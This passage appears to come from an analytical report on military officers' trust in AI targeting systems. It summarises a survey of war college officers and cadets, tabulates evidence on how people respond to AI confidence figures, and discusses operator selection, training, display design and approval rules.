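*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 conjoint survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. A conjoint survey varies several features of a system at once to estimate how much each one matters. The officers read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war, each with a random combination of nine features, and rated their trust from 1 to 5. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25.

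| Change in the description | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Civilian deaths: lowest level to highest | −0.31 |
| Precision: moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
| Control: shared with a human to fully autonomous | −0.09 |
| Regulation: none to international | +0.09 |
| Purpose: strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission: medium to high | +0.05 |

Civilian deaths reduced trust the most, by more than a full step on the original scale. No other change in the table moved trust by even half a step. Officers trusted systems with shared control more than either fully autonomous or manually operated ones. Whether the system worked on the ground, in the air or in space made no clear difference to trust, nor did which other countries used it.

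Lushenko describes what appears to be the same survey in an article for the Modern War Institute, where he reports nearly 100 good responses from a convenience sample of officers. He also surveyed nearly 500 officer cadets the following month. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept systems that misidentified targets more often, particularly if those systems contributed most to the mission. The difference could come from age, rank or experience.

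The survey has limited relevance to confidence outputs. "Precision" described the system as a whole, and the surveyed officers knew how many civilians it would kill, while the officer reviewing the truck can only estimate that number. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenario he quotes only describes the Army adopting a new technology in a war. The surveyed officers also rated their trust without having to act on it. The loss of 0.09 for full autonomy is an average, so it may combine officers who hardly minded with others like the one who wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

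### What researchers have measured, and in whom

None of the experiments with military staff described so far gave them a graded confidence figure for each target. The evidence on how individuals respond to such figures therefore comes from civilians:

| Difference between people | Military staff | Civilians | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a confidence figure | Not measured | Wide variation, most people improving with feedback | That officers vary as much |
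| Stated trust | Did not predict aviators' use of automation | Mixed results | That a questionnaire can identify officers who rely on AI too much |
| Self-confidence | Not tested against use of AI advice | People surer of themselves follow AI less | That overconfident officers ignore good figures |
| Expertise | Studied in pilots, without confidence figures | No comparison with experts | That experienced officers use figures better |
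| Knowledge of AI | No steady link among cadets, who learned only how well tested the adviser was | Mixed results | That AI courses improve the use of figures |
| Tolerance of risk | Not measured with confidence figures | Not measured with confidence figures | That it explains different decisions at the same figure |

### Selection, training and display

Armed forces have little reason to select target reviewers by asking how much they trust automation. They would learn more by having candidates review many cases with known answers, but they would still have to decide what to select for. Officers may all read the system's confidence figure correctly yet differ in how high it must be before they approve a strike. A personnel office that keeps only officers with similar thresholds is in effect deciding how many wrong strikes to risk.

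Training should probably be tailored to the individual too. A general warning about automation bias might help an officer who puts too much weight on high scores, but it could make things worse for one who already discounts good advice. After an exercise, instructors could show each officer how many of the trucks they approved at a score of 0.85 were launchers, and how many launchers they rejected at that score.

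A display cannot easily correct for every operator. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports better decisions after calibrated figures were adjusted for the way people typically distort probabilities. But operators distort them in different ways. For an officer who halves the log-odds to act on a probability of 0.85, the screen would have to show 0.97. A colleague who multiplies the log-odds by 1.5 would treat that same figure as above 0.99. Adjusting the figure for each person would avoid this, but the two officers would then see different numbers for the same truck and find it harder to discuss. It seems safer to show everyone the same calibrated figure, the system's recent false-alarm rate and evidence they can check in the footage.

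A rule that "an operator" must approve each nomination does not account for differences between operators. Both kinds of officer in the invented group of ten would comply with it. A stricter rule could require every operator to pass a test on the same cases, with the same intelligence, and limit how much their approval rates differ at a given confidence level. The limit should apply only to the test, because an operator on duty may have intelligence that the others lack.
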